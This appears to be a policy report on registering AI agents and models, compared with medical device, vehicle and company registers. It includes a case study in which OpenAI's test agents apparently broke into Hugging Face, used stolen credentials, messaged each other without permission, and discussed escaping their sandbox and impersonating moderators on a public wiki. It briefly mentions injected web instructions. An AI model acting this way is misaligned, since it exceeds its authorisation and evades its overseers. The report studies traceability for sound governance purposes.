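The three codes serve different purposes, and the same event affects them differently. For Estonia's code, the table follows Ilves's description. For the two Chinese codes, it shows what would follow from numbering an agent or a body, since some outcomes depend on rules that a registrar would have to set.

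| | Estonia's agent code | A code for a software agent | A code for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it refers to | A person's relation to the software acting for that person | The agent | The machine |
| Question it answers | For whom was the software acting? | Which agent acted? | Which machine was there? |
| The owner copies the software | No change | Copies share the code, unless each gets its own | No change |
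| A new model replaces the old one | No change | New code, or a new version under the old one | No change |
| Somebody else buys the agent or robot | The buyer uses a different code | The entry gets a new owner | The entry gets a new owner |
| When the registrar can close it | When the owner gives it up or dies | When the company withdraws the agent | When a recycler takes the machine apart |

Estonia's code is the most stable because it does not require a definition of an agent. It only needs to refer to the person's existing entry in the population register. The two other kinds of code provide facts about the software or machine that Estonia's leaves out.

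One purchase could involve all three codes. Suppose Jaan's mother has a humanoid robot that detects that the fridge has no milk, and a shopping agent on the robot orders groceries for €90 instead of €9. The robot's code would show which machine had checked the fridge. The agent's code would show which program had placed the order, and her Estonian agent code would show that the program was acting for her. If her mandate allowed purchases of up to €20, the shop's computer could have refused the order before anybody had to investigate it.

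## Could a register trace a harmful act back to the system and the people behind it?

Jaan's mother could find out which program had ordered €90 of groceries because the order contained the program's identifying code. An investigator can use a register to look up who is responsible for a code, but has to find the code first. Whether the investigator can find it depends on what the agent left behind where the harm happened.

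In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards agency develop ways to discover, verify and monitor agents on an organisation's network. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer comparing agents to cars, which have licence plates so that a police officer "or the person you just rear-ended" can find out who is responsible. A plate is useful because a witness can read it at the scene, but an email or a bank transfer shows an agent's registration number only if somebody has included it.

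### From the act to a person

Suppose a bakery pays €6,000 after an AI agent emails it an invoice for flour it never ordered. Nobody knows yet whether this was fraud or a mistake. An investigator needs five records to find someone responsible for the invoice.

| Link | Record needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| From the act to the instance | A signed request, or another trace such as a network address | The bakery and its email provider |
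| From the instance to the deployment | A platform log of the conversations each deployment ran | The company whose computers ran the agent |
| From the deployment to the version | A log of the weights in use at that moment | The operator |
| From the version and deployment to the developer and operator | The register entries | The registrar |
| From the operator to the responsible person | A customer or staff record of who gave the agent its task | The operator |

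The registrar holds only one of the five records. Companies hold the others and may have deleted them, may refuse to hand them over, or may be in another country. If the platform deletes its logs after 30 days and the bakery notices the false invoice after 60, the trace ends at the platform.

A signed request is the best starting point. The agent's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the email, and the bakery's software checks it with a matching public key. This proves that somebody with the secret key sent exactly this email. But a thief may have copied the key, which is why Cybernetica wanted Estonia's agents to have credentials as strong as an ID card. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services, as a primary target of state-sponsored hackers. The platform log is a second check. If it shows no email to the bakery at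 that time, the operator may also be a victim.

Other traces are weaker. Some developers put hidden marks in the text or images their models produce, but Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove or forge these marks with fairly simple changes. If the operator has no log of versions, testing the model's ancestry might help identify it, provided the investigator can still query the model.

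The chain gets longer when agents delegate. If the bakery's invoice came from an agent working for a second agent, which was working for a third, the investigator has to trace each handover. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that such agents rarely verify one another cryptographically, and they describe a system that would record every handover as a separate, verifiable link. Even if 90 per cent of handovers had such a record, a chain of three handovers would be fully recorded only 73 per cent of the time.

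### The chance of a complete trace

The table uses invented figures to show which link matters most. It gives each link a chance of success and multiplies these chances as the investigator moves along the chain.

| What the investigator needs | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery has a usable trace of the instance | 40% | 40% |
| The platform log still covers that conversation | 90% | 36% |
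| The operator's log shows the version | 95% | 34% |
| The register has the deployment and the version | 80% | 27% |
| The operator can name the person responsible | 90% | 25% |

The investigator would succeed in about one case in four. The main limit is the trace at the bakery, because the investigator can't succeed without one and only 40 per cent of harmful acts leave a usable trace. If that share doubled to 80 per cent, the chance of success would rise from 25 to 49 per cent. If every operator registered instead, it would rise only to 31 per cent. On these figures, a government would achieve more by getting email providers, banks and shops to ask agents for signatures than by searching for the last unregistered operators.

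Multiplying the figures in this way unrealistically assumes that the links are independent, so that an operator outside the register is as likely to leave a trace as one inside it. An operator that registers receives the credential it needs to sign its agent's messages, while one that hides from the registrar will probably also try to leave no trace.

Suppose 1,000 harmful acts consist of 800 accidents and 200 deliberate acts. The overall shares of acts with a trace and with a register entry are the same as before, but each share now differs between accidents and deliberate acts.

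| | Accidents | Deliberate acts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Usable trace | 48% | 8% | 40% |
| Entry in the register | 97% | 12% | 80% |
| The other three links together | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Complete trace | 36% | 0.7% | 29% |

The average is slightly better than the simple calculation suggested, though investigators could trace more than a third of the accidents but only one or two of the 200 deliberate acts. Even that last figure is probably too high, because criminals are also more likely to delete logs and to rent computers under a false name.

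### How investigators identified the source of the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators can sometimes trace a harmful act without an identifying number by comparing other evidence. They did this in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. Accounts differ on when Hugging Face noticed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it detected the attack on Saturday 11 July if the attack ended on Monday 13 July. By Thursday, the company had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to law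 enforcement, but it still did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial service or a downloaded open-weight model.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring software flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and at first nobody saw a connection. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own intruder. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face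 had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

It therefore took four days after the public disclosure to identify the source, and each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI could perhaps have been quicker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams noticed agents exchanging messages without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The Record says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack at all if Hugging Face had not analysed its logs with an open-weight model, which it used after the commercial models it tried first refused.

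The investigation also depended on OpenAI's willingness to look for the cause and publish it. If the agents had belonged to a criminal running a downloaded model at home, nobody would have called Hugging Face to compare credentials.

### What a register entry would have added

OpenAI's agents used two models. The one that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a register of released models would not have included it. Even a register with the nine reporting duties proposed earlier might not have listed it. Those duties require a developer to report a model when a large training run ends, or when its staff start using the model for anything except testing. OpenAI was using this model for research and tests, and did not stop all training related to it until 25 July.

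This gap matters because other developers have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A developer should therefore have to register a model before any test in which it could harm someone outside the company, even if the model is still in training.

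The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public but ran with reduced safeguards for the test. A register entry for the public version would have described a system with stronger safeguards than the one that took part in the intrusion, so the test version would have needed its own deployment number.

But Hugging Face could not have learned from a register entry whose agents these were. The agents had no permission to be there and no reason to show a registration number. They also used other people's accounts, so investigators could have traced a name in a log to somebody who had nothing to do with the attack.

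A register could have sped up the search by providing a contact at every developer. Hugging Face could have sent each contact a list of suspicious accounts and server names and asked them to check their logs. Contact details would have achieved little without a legal duty on developers to search, since the two companies were already in touch on 17 July and still needed three more days to discover the connection. If Hugging Face had sent the list on 14 July and developers had been required to reply within 48 hours, OpenAI might have recognised its agents by 16 July. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents were still active in OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

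A register entry would probably have been more useful for the shutdown. By 23 July, OpenAI had switched off the research model and its close relatives, except for one rarely used checkpoint (a saved state of a model), which it found and shut down on 29 July. A register that listed every version in use, with links to its parents, would have given staff a list to work through. A complete internal inventory would have done the same, and a duty to register might have forced OpenAI to keep one.

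The register would have been least useful for finding a responsible person. OpenAI said no human had directed the agents' actions, so no customer or employee had ordered the attack. An entry could have named the employee in charge of the test, but a court would still have to decide whether that person or the company was at fault. Davis Wright Tremaine points out a similar gap in the AI AGENT Act, which does not settle who bears the loss when an agent with a verified identity does something its user never authorised.

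### Names that agents give themselves

Outside researchers faced a harder task when they found agents posting on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents, which had used the site as a message board for about two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents had made up for themselves, or about five messages per name. Researchers can't tell from the names alone whether there were 3,700 agents or far fewer that kept changing names.

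The evidence for OpenAI's involvement included two of those names, "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". According to SiliconANGLE, much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. Both clues are suggestive, but neither is strong. Anyone can choose a name, and some of the messages discussed impersonating the wiki's moderators. Azure also has many other customers. Investigators told Reuters that agents had used more than ten other sites in a similar way. They also traced some of the activity to Azure addresses, but Reuters could not verify every claim.

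Microsoft's customer records could settle much of this, because they should show who was renting a particular machine at a given time. Private researchers can't demand those records, but the police or a regulator could. If the law also required customers to tell their cloud provider the registration number of each AI deployment, the regulator could go directly from an Azure address to a register entry. This would not require the wiki to check signatures, which a small site run by volunteers is unlikely to do.

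### Is a register worth having if criminals avoid it?

Many people who use AI to do harm will never register. Bengio and colleagues describe many open-weight models that people have retrained for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, and the people who make these images will not report their deployments to a government office.

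Supporters of registration can reply that platforms could refuse unregistered agents. The AI AGENT Act takes this approach. Davis Wright Tremaine compares it to a separate door for agents, where a platform can check an agent's registration and withdraw its access. A platform that refused an agent would have to report the refusal to the FTC, which could review it.

This could work well for an agent that needs something only the platform can provide, such as a hotel room or a bank transfer. It would not stop agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which bypassed the normal means of access. An agent can also pretend to be a human visitor, and platforms that try to detect this will make mistakes. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a day, of whom 500 are hidden agents. Its software detects 90 per cent of the agents but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the humans. If the shop turned away everyone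 flagged, it would refuse 450 agents and 190 people, so about three in ten of those refused would be human. It would do better to ask flagged visitors for further proof.

A registered agent may also do harm on behalf of someone other than its owner. If a seller hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the agent's registration number leads an investigator to the owner, who may have lost money too. To find the seller, the investigator needs the agent's record of the pages it read.

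The strongest argument for a register is that recalls reach honest operators. A recall needs no evidence from the scene, so it avoids the weakest step in tracing an act. In the invented example, honest operators in the register caused 776 of the 1,000 harmful acts. Recalls would have prevented about 700 of these if they had covered every fault and 90 per cent of the operators had responded in time. If 200 of the acts had been accidents and 800 deliberate, the same recalls would have prevented only about 175.

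The value of recalls therefore depends on how much harm is accidental, and there is no reliable count. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the case for a register, since it came from a well-known company that did not intend to attack anyone and switched its models off when it discovered what they had done. Such cases may become less typical. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and their users will include people who would ignore a recall.

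Finally, supporters argue that absence from the register is itself a warning sign. But absence means little while many honest developers are also unregistered. The same objection applies to Hadfield and colleagues' version of the argument.

Platforms can use the signal better than the police can, because a bank can check immediately whether an agent requesting a payment has a valid number. Most unregistered agents would probably be harmless, so the bank should not treat a missing number as proof of fraud. It could hold the payment for a day or ask the customer to confirm it. If an unregistered agent had been handling the bakery's payments, such a delay might have given the baker time to notice that nobody had ordered any flour.

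## Would a register built for cars, medical devices or companies fit AI better?

States designed population registers for people, who can't be copied, retrained or sold. Other registrars deal with things that leave the factory in thousands of identical units, receive software updates and change owners. McKernon and colleagues borrowed from registers of medical devices, chemicals and nuclear material when they designed their register of AI models. Medical devices, vehicles and companies are the most useful comparisons here, because their registrars have rules for situations that never arise with people.

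### Medical devices and their two-part code

Most medical devices sold in the United States and the European Union have a unique device identifier (UDI). Its fixed part, the device identifier, identifies the model and its maker. Its variable part, the production identifier, gives details such as the batch, serial number, expiry date or software version. Each pacemaker has its own UDI because the UDI includes a serial number, while syringes from the same batch share one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), its main law on medical devices, states that "unique" does not mean a separate number for every unit.

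Under this law, software needs a new device identifier when a change affects its original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. Examples include a new or modified algorithm and a new operating platform. A minor revision, such as a security patch or an efficiency improvement, requires only a new production identifier. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), a guide endorsed by representatives of the member states, adds that a new product name or user interface language requires a new device identifier.

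This rule could improve the five-field AI number proposed earlier, which gives a model a new version number whether the developer retrained it or only rounded its weights. Under the device rule, a model would get a new version number if retraining changed its answers. A rounded copy that gave practically the same answers could keep the version number and get a new build number.

The weakness is that the maker decides which kind of change it has made. The American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unique Device Identification* (2013), is looser still. It defines a version as all devices whose specifications and performance fall within limits set by the company that labels them. Under a rule like this, an AI developer could set wide limits and retrain its model every month under one number. An AI registrar would have to set the limits itself, for example by requiring a new number whenever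 more than a certain share of the model's answers to a standard set of questions changed.

Both systems also have rules for combined and relabelled products. A CT scanner with several components gets one code for the whole, and any component that is also sold separately as a device has its own. The maker must put the scanner's code on the part least likely to be replaced, the same rule suggested earlier for humanoid robots. An American company that relabels someone else's device must assign a new device identifier and keep a record linking it to the old one.

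### How much hospitals use the codes

A medical device's unique device identifier (UDI) helps a patient only if the hospital records it. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Top 10 Articles of 2025, #4*, an assessment by the barcode organisation GS1 US found that most manufacturers now print the UDI on their devices, but hospitals don't consistently scan it during treatment. RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory specialists, reports that federal auditors found the same problem among insurers, which makes it harder to identify patients with a particular device.

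Recall notices have often omitted the code too. Healthcare Purchasing News' *UDIs in recalls and beyond*, written some time after July 2019, reported that less than 20 per cent of American notices included a UDI. That was nearly ten times the figure for 2016, so the share may be much higher now.

American hospitals will soon have a stronger reason to record the identifying codes (UDIs) of implants. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a rule from the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, adds the recording of these codes to a reporting programme from 2027. Hospitals must meet the programme's requirements to receive their full yearly payment increase. In the version proposed in April, which FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System* describes, a hospital would answer yes or no to whether it had recorded the complete UDI of every implant. A yes would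 not prove that the records were complete, but having to answer would at least make somebody responsible for checking.

Recalls also need staff. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counted 3,934 American recalls that began in the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, of which 62 per cent were still open when the auditors analysed the data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but missed this target in 74 per cent of cases. Officials told the auditors that they had too few people, so they often skipped visits to check that hospitals had received and followed the instructions. An open recall does not necessarily mean that a dangerous device is still in use, since only the paperwork may be late. But an AI registrar with too few staff could build up the same backlog, even if its identification numbers were perfect.

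Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96 per cent of these recalls. If AI developers stopped testing their models after release, a registrar would know of few faults to warn anyone about.

Unlike a syringe, AI software can send its own identifying number. The European Union already requires medical software without a screen to be able to send its UDI through an API, a connection for other programs. A hospital's record system could save the number with every answer, so nurses wouldn't have to scan anything. The number might also be added automatically to problem reports, which are often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI and found extensive gaps in important fields.

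### Vehicles have a type, a body and a keeper

Vehicle authorities use three separate records. A type approval covers a design, which an authority checks before the maker sells cars of that type. The vehicle identification number (VIN) identifies one car. The maker marks it permanently on the body, and it stays the same when the car is sold or repainted. The registration links the car to a person or company and usually to a number plate.

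In Britain a car's registration names its keeper, who is responsible for the car but may not own it. A leasing company can own a car while the customer is its keeper. When the car changes hands, the seller tells the authority who the new keeper is. Many American states make owners renew their registration every year or two.

Suppose a maker has sold 200,000 cars of one type and discovers that 50,000 have faulty steering motors. The type approval shows which design is affected, the maker's factory records give the VINs of the 50,000 cars, and the registration authority can look up the keepers' addresses. Finding the keepers this way doesn't require the maker to know who bought the cars second-hand or the authority to know anything about motors.

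Much of this division would work for AI. A model version resembles a type, and an operator resembles a keeper. The middle record, for the individual car, is harder to adapt because a copied file has no physical body to mark with a number. A deployment can be registered instead, but only if an operator declares it, whereas a police officer can find the VIN on an unregistered car.

Vehicles increasingly change through software as well. In a talk for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) said that manufacturers intended to use updates to add functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road. A car could therefore have the same VIN and keeper as last year but steer differently. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to record the purpose of each update, which systems it may affect, whether it affects their approval and whether it has passed its tests.

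The regulation also provides for a software number called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the technical regulation that applies. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so its software can have an R79SWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes the RXSWIN as an identifier that the manufacturer defines. It changes when an update requires a new or extended type approval, but can stay the same after a small correction. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer has to declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through a standard socket.

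An authority cannot test every software update to every car, so it mainly checks how the manufacturer manages updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that agency staff assess the company's management system and interview the people involved. In the European Union, the software rules have applied to all new types of car since July 2024. An AI registrar might similarly audit how a developer tests and numbers its updates, then let the developer register routine ones automatically. This would be faster than reviewing each update, but a developer with good procedures on paper could still release a bad update.

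European rules for vehicles built in stages are a close match for fine-tuning. If a company buys an approved van and turns it into a motorhome, the van maker remains responsible for the approval of its own work, and the converter for whatever it adds or changes. The European Commission's guidelines on modified AI models divide duties in much the same way.

### Companies can merge, split and lapse

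The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies, funds and other organisations, mainly those in financial markets. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks struggled to work out how much the many parts of Lehman Brothers owed them.

The company register is a useful comparison for AI because companies, like models, can merge. If company A absorbs company B, A keeps its LEI. The issuer retires B's code and links it to A, so anyone who finds B in an old contract can see who took over its obligations. If a company splits and disappears, its entry can name several successors. An AI model can also have several parents or several descendants, but a merged model doesn't replace its parents. Plover's descendants Knot and Teal both stayed in use after another company merged them into Merlin, so their entries would have to remain active.

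An LEI entry also names the company's direct parent and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group. Under the accounting definition used, a parent is normally the company that includes the other's figures in its consolidated accounts. By mid-2026, 99 per cent of registrants had reported on their parents, according to the *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system. Of the entries, 89 per cent reported no direct parent under this definition, 4 per cent had a direct parent with an LEI, 4 per cent had one without an LEI, and 3 per cent did not make the information public.

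This definition would be too narrow for AI. A joint venture with two equal owners may have no parent in the accounts, because neither owner consolidates it. If an AI register counted a model as a parent only when it supplied most of another's weights, it would list Knot as Merlin's only parent and omit Teal, which supplied 25 per cent. Such links are also hard to verify. In the LEI register, issuers had fully confirmed only 51.2 per cent of the recorded links to direct parents with an LEI, and 42.6 per cent were based solely on what the company reported.

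Each organisation has to renew its LEI every year by rechecking the entry with the issuer. If it doesn't, the entry lapses. A lapsed code still refers to the same company, but users can see that nobody has checked the details recently. Retirement is a separate status, which GLEIF (2026) says applies to organisations that have ceased operations.

In the second quarter of 2026, the LEI renewal rate was 57.1 per cent. At the end of June, about 38 per cent of LEIs, or nearly 1.2 million codes, had lapsed. In Japan 89.8 per cent of companies renewed, compared with 2.2 per cent in China. A company that needed a code for a single transaction has little reason to pay for another year, but these totals don't show how many of the lapsed codes belong to such companies.

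The twice-yearly confirmation proposed for AI deployments could have the same problem. If 38 per cent of 1 million deployments lapsed, officials would have to ask 380,000 operators whether their systems were still running. At ten minutes each, this would take about 63,000 hours. Automatic confirmation would reduce the work, and insurers or customers could refuse systems whose entries had lapsed.

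An LEI doesn't depend on the survival of the office that issued it. When the Zagreb stock exchange stopped issuing codes in 2026, a newly accredited Croatian issuer took over more than 2,200 of them. An AI register that uses private registrars should also arrange for another registrar to take over when one stops.

### The four registers compared

The table scores how well each register's rules would handle five features of AI. A score of 2 means the rules would need little change, 1 means they would need considerable change, and 0 means they offer little help.

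| | Population register | Medical devices | Vehicles | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0: assumes one body | 2: identical units can share a code | 1: a type covers all copies, but a VIN needs a body | 0: a company has no identical copies |
| Many parents | 1: two at most | 1: links to an earlier label or separate components | 1: links between building stages | 2: mergers and splits |
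| Frequent change | 1: new facts under one number, but no versions | 2: major and minor changes affect different parts of the code | 2: software numbers and audits of updates | 1: mainly a yearly check |
| Transfer | 0: a person has no owner | 1: relabelling, but no record of each user | 2: new keeper, same VIN | 1: new parent, same code |
| End of life | 0: death is final | 2: old entries stay and nobody reuses the code | 1: scrapping needs a body | 2: lapsed and retired are different |
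| Total | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The scores are judgements, and another reader could easily change several of them by a point. The differences between the device, vehicle and company registers are therefore too small to matter. The population register's low score is less sensitive to such changes, but it is unsurprising because people don't have most of the five features.

A reason to prefer the device register for end of life is that it allows for products that return. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that reintroduces a discontinued device without significant changes may reuse the device's old identifier, but nobody may give that identifier to another device. This rule would easily fit Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, which customers could still use after its official retirement.

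### One model in three hospitals

Suppose a hospital supplier, developer 4620, fine-tunes the open-weight model Plover on medical records. The result, Dunlin, suggests drug doses, and three hospitals use it. Plover's number is 3107-26-01.

In Europe, Dunlin would need a UDI because a program that recommends doses for individual patients is a medical device. Plover would not need one, because its developer offers it as a general model with no medical purpose. The device register would lead an investigator to Dunlin's supplier but not to Plover's developer. An AI register could extend the relabelling rule to general models, so that the supplier had to link Dunlin to Plover.

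The next table combines this link with rules from the other registers.

| Date | What happens | Change in the register | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The supplier finishes Dunlin | New number 4620-01-01, build 1, with a link to 3107-26-01 | Relabelled devices |
| 12 April 2027 | Three hospitals start using it | Deployments 70311 to 70313, each with a hospital as keeper | Vehicle registration |
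| 10 May 2027 | The supplier compresses the file, and the suggested doses stay the same | Build 2 of version 01 | Minor revision of device software |
| 6 September 2027 | The supplier releases a retrained model that suggests some different doses | Version 02, build 1 | Major change to device software |
| 31 December 2027 | One hospital forgets to confirm its entry | The entry lapses but stays in the register | LEI renewal |
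| 14 February 2028 | A larger company absorbs the supplier | The supplier's entry links to its successor, and Dunlin keeps its number | LEI merger |

On 3 April 2028 Plover's developer reports that the model sometimes ignores poor kidney function when it calculates a dose. The registrar follows the link from Plover to Dunlin and contacts the supplier's successor, whose tests find the fault in version 01 of Dunlin but not in version 02. The registrar warns all three hospitals, including the one whose entry has lapsed.

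The hospitals then have to find the patients. Suppose each hospital switched to version 02 ward by ward between September and November. By the time the last ward had switched, each hospital had used Dunlin for 1,500 patients, 900 of them with version 01. A hospital that saved the version number with every suggestion can review those 900 patients immediately, but one that recorded only the name "Dunlin" has to check all 1,500. At 20 minutes per patient, the 600 extra checks take 200 hours, and some patients with the wrong dose will wait longer for a call.

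None of the borrowed rules would reach a fourth hospital that obtained Dunlin's file from a former employee of the supplier and never registered.

### What the population register still does best

A population register aims to include everybody who lives in the country. The other registers are narrower, which suits their purposes. Many companies never need an LEI, a car kept on private land may need no registration, and the device databases list models without showing where each unit is. A registrar who aims to list everyone has to find out who is missing, as Skatteverket does with its estimates. An AI registrar should do the same, even if the law covers only some deployments, such as those in hospitals and banks.

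Authorities in a country with a population register can also use the same number for the same person. Records of medical devices can lack such a shared number. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* cites a South Korean study by Choi and colleagues that tried to link unique device identifiers (UDIs) with the codes insurers use for claims. Only 32.62 per cent of 42,171 claim codes had registered UDIs, with an average of 53 UDIs per claim code. An insurer's record could therefore narrow the search to a group of devices, but often not to the right one.

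The work of matching numbers grows quickly with the number of authorities. If ten authorities each gave Dunlin their own number, they would need 45 lists to translate directly between each pair of numbers (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If they all stored Dunlin's registration number next to their own, they wouldn't need these lists.

An AI register could also identify the people and companies responsible for a system by the official numbers they already have, as Sweden's vehicle register does with the owner's personal number. If a hospital were recorded under its company number, the AI registrar would learn from the company register when it moved or merged with another hospital, without waiting for the hospital's next report.

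## What harm could a central register of AI systems do?

When many offices file people under the same number, a hospital can find the right patient quickly, and a government can find particular people it wants to harm just as quickly. Germany took control of an up-to-date system of population registers in the Netherlands in 1940.

### The Dutch registers under German occupation

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and in 1938 they began to keep a separate card for each resident. That year H. W. Methorst, director of the national statistics office, wrote that the new system would follow people "from cradle to grave" (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001, *The Dark Side of Numbers*). In 1936, he and J. L. Lentz had written that the data on each person could become complete enough to form a "paper human" (quoted in Young, *Administration II*).

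According to Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, the occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews from these cards. Lentz, by then the head of the registers' inspectorate, objected that the cards showed only who belonged to a Jewish congregation. The German definition depended on grandparents, and tracing those would take years. In January 1941 the occupiers therefore ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their municipality, generally within a month. Very few refused, partly because many assumed that officials could easily find the facts anyway.

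Clerks then marked the cards of Jewish residents with a J and put a clip on top. By October the inspectorate had counted 140,001 people as fully Jewish under the German rules. The municipalities kept all addresses current, so in 1942 they could give new lists to the office that organised the deportations. Most victims either received a summons at the address on their card or were taken from there by the police.

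About 104,000 Jews from the Netherlands, or 74 per cent, did not survive the Holocaust, compared with 38 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, according to Griffioen and Zeller in *The Netherlands*. Historians disagree about how much the registers contributed to the Dutch death rate. Seltzer and Anderson consider them important, and point out that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, probably because they avoided registration. Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on the German police, who had sole control of the deportations and deceived their victims, and on the late growth of networks that hid people.

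Tammes compared 21 countries and areas and found no significant link between registration and the share of Jews killed. In Lithuania and Ukraine, killing squads and local helpers murdered most Jews without registering them first. Survival also varied greatly between Dutch municipalities, even though all of them had carried out the registration. But since no municipality refused, this comparison can't show what would have happened without registration. Tammes accepts that registration seems to explain part of the high Dutch death rate.

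The register was therefore not necessary for mass murder, but it gave the occupiers current addresses. It did not record the fact they most wanted, but they obtained it within months by ordering people to report it.

### How the Social Security number spread

An identification number can also spread to new uses without a hostile takeover. The United States introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Story of the Social Security Number*, state unemployment offices began using it almost immediately, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one. Within months, officials were issuing numbers to anyone who asked. Some employers handed out the Social Security application form with their own questionnaires about religion and union membership, until the government warned them to stop.

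In June 1937 the Social Security Board promised in its first regulation to keep its information confidential. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9397, in which he favoured a "single, unduplicated" numbering system for federal agencies because it would save money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number*, federal agencies widely adopted the number in the 1960s. Congress set some limits on its use in the Privacy Act of 1974.

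Disputes over the reuse of government records continue. Knutson reports in *New Lawsuit challenges Trump's 'flagrantly unlawful' bid to create federal voter database* that a privacy organisation sued on 1 September 2026 over plans for a national voter registry. An appeals court also refused to pause a ruling that blocked the expansion of SAVE, a federal database for checking immigration status, according to *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*, a press release from the privacy group EPIC.

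### What agents reveal about their owners

A central register could expose private facts about the people who use AI agents. Jaan, the Estonian with a tax program, might also let his agent order medicine, book a divorce lawyer and pay his union fees. A list of these permissions would reveal an illness, a failing marriage and his union membership, even if nobody read the agent's messages. On most accounts, today's AI systems have no privacy of their own, so a registration number does not harm the systems themselves.

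Checking the permissions creates further records. If every shop and clinic asked a central computer whether Jaan's agent code was valid, and the agent made 20 requests a day, the computer's log would gain 7,300 lines about him a year. The agent could instead carry a signed credential, and the shop could check both the credential and a daily list of cancelled codes itself. The registrar would then have no record of the purchase, but a thief with a stolen key could keep using it until the next list came out.

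A register of deployments would reveal less about individuals but a good deal about organisations. A government hostile to immigrants could search it for chatbots that give immigration advice and get the names and addresses of the charities that run them. Leaving out each deployment's purpose would make this harder, but the registrar needs the purpose to limit a recall to, say, medical chatbots. The Dutch case also suggests that a government could order operators to report their deployments' purposes if the register left them out.

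### A single target for thieves

McKernon and colleagues list facts about frontier models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The location of data centres and the names of people with access to a model could help saboteurs or thieves. Test results could show criminals how to get around a model's safeguards. Details of a model's size, computing and training methods could help competitors and encourage developers to race each other.

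A register would add another copy of these secrets, while developers would still hold their own. Suppose 20 developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious theft in a year. On average, 0.4 developers would lose their secrets each year. A register holding all 20 sets of secrets, with the same 2 per cent risk, would double the average number of sets stolen. It would also raise the chance of losing all 20 sets in one year from practically zero to 2 per cent.

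McKernon and colleagues reply that the register should collect only necessary information, admit only approved officials and have strong physical and digital protection. They compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material, which is mostly closed to the public. But their list of fields includes test results and security measures, so a thief would still get much of the information they worry about.

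The registrar could store only a hash of each test report and leave the report with the developer. An investigator could request the report later and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. This would protect the contents well, but a developer could refuse to hand over the report, lose it or go bankrupt.

### Costs for small developers

Filling in the same registration form takes a larger share of a small company's working time than of a large one's. Suppose registering a model takes 40 hours. A company with three employees, who each work 1,700 hours a year, would spend 0.8 per cent of its working time on one model. A company with 3,000 employees could register ten models and spend less than 0.01 per cent.

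McKernon and colleagues accept that heavy reporting could slow innovation and discourage companies from complying. Their main answer is to exempt nearly everyone, since only a handful of companies can build frontier models. They add that regulators should avoid overburdening start-ups if the rules later cover them. They also base fines on turnover, because a fixed sum that a large company would hardly notice could ruin a small research team.

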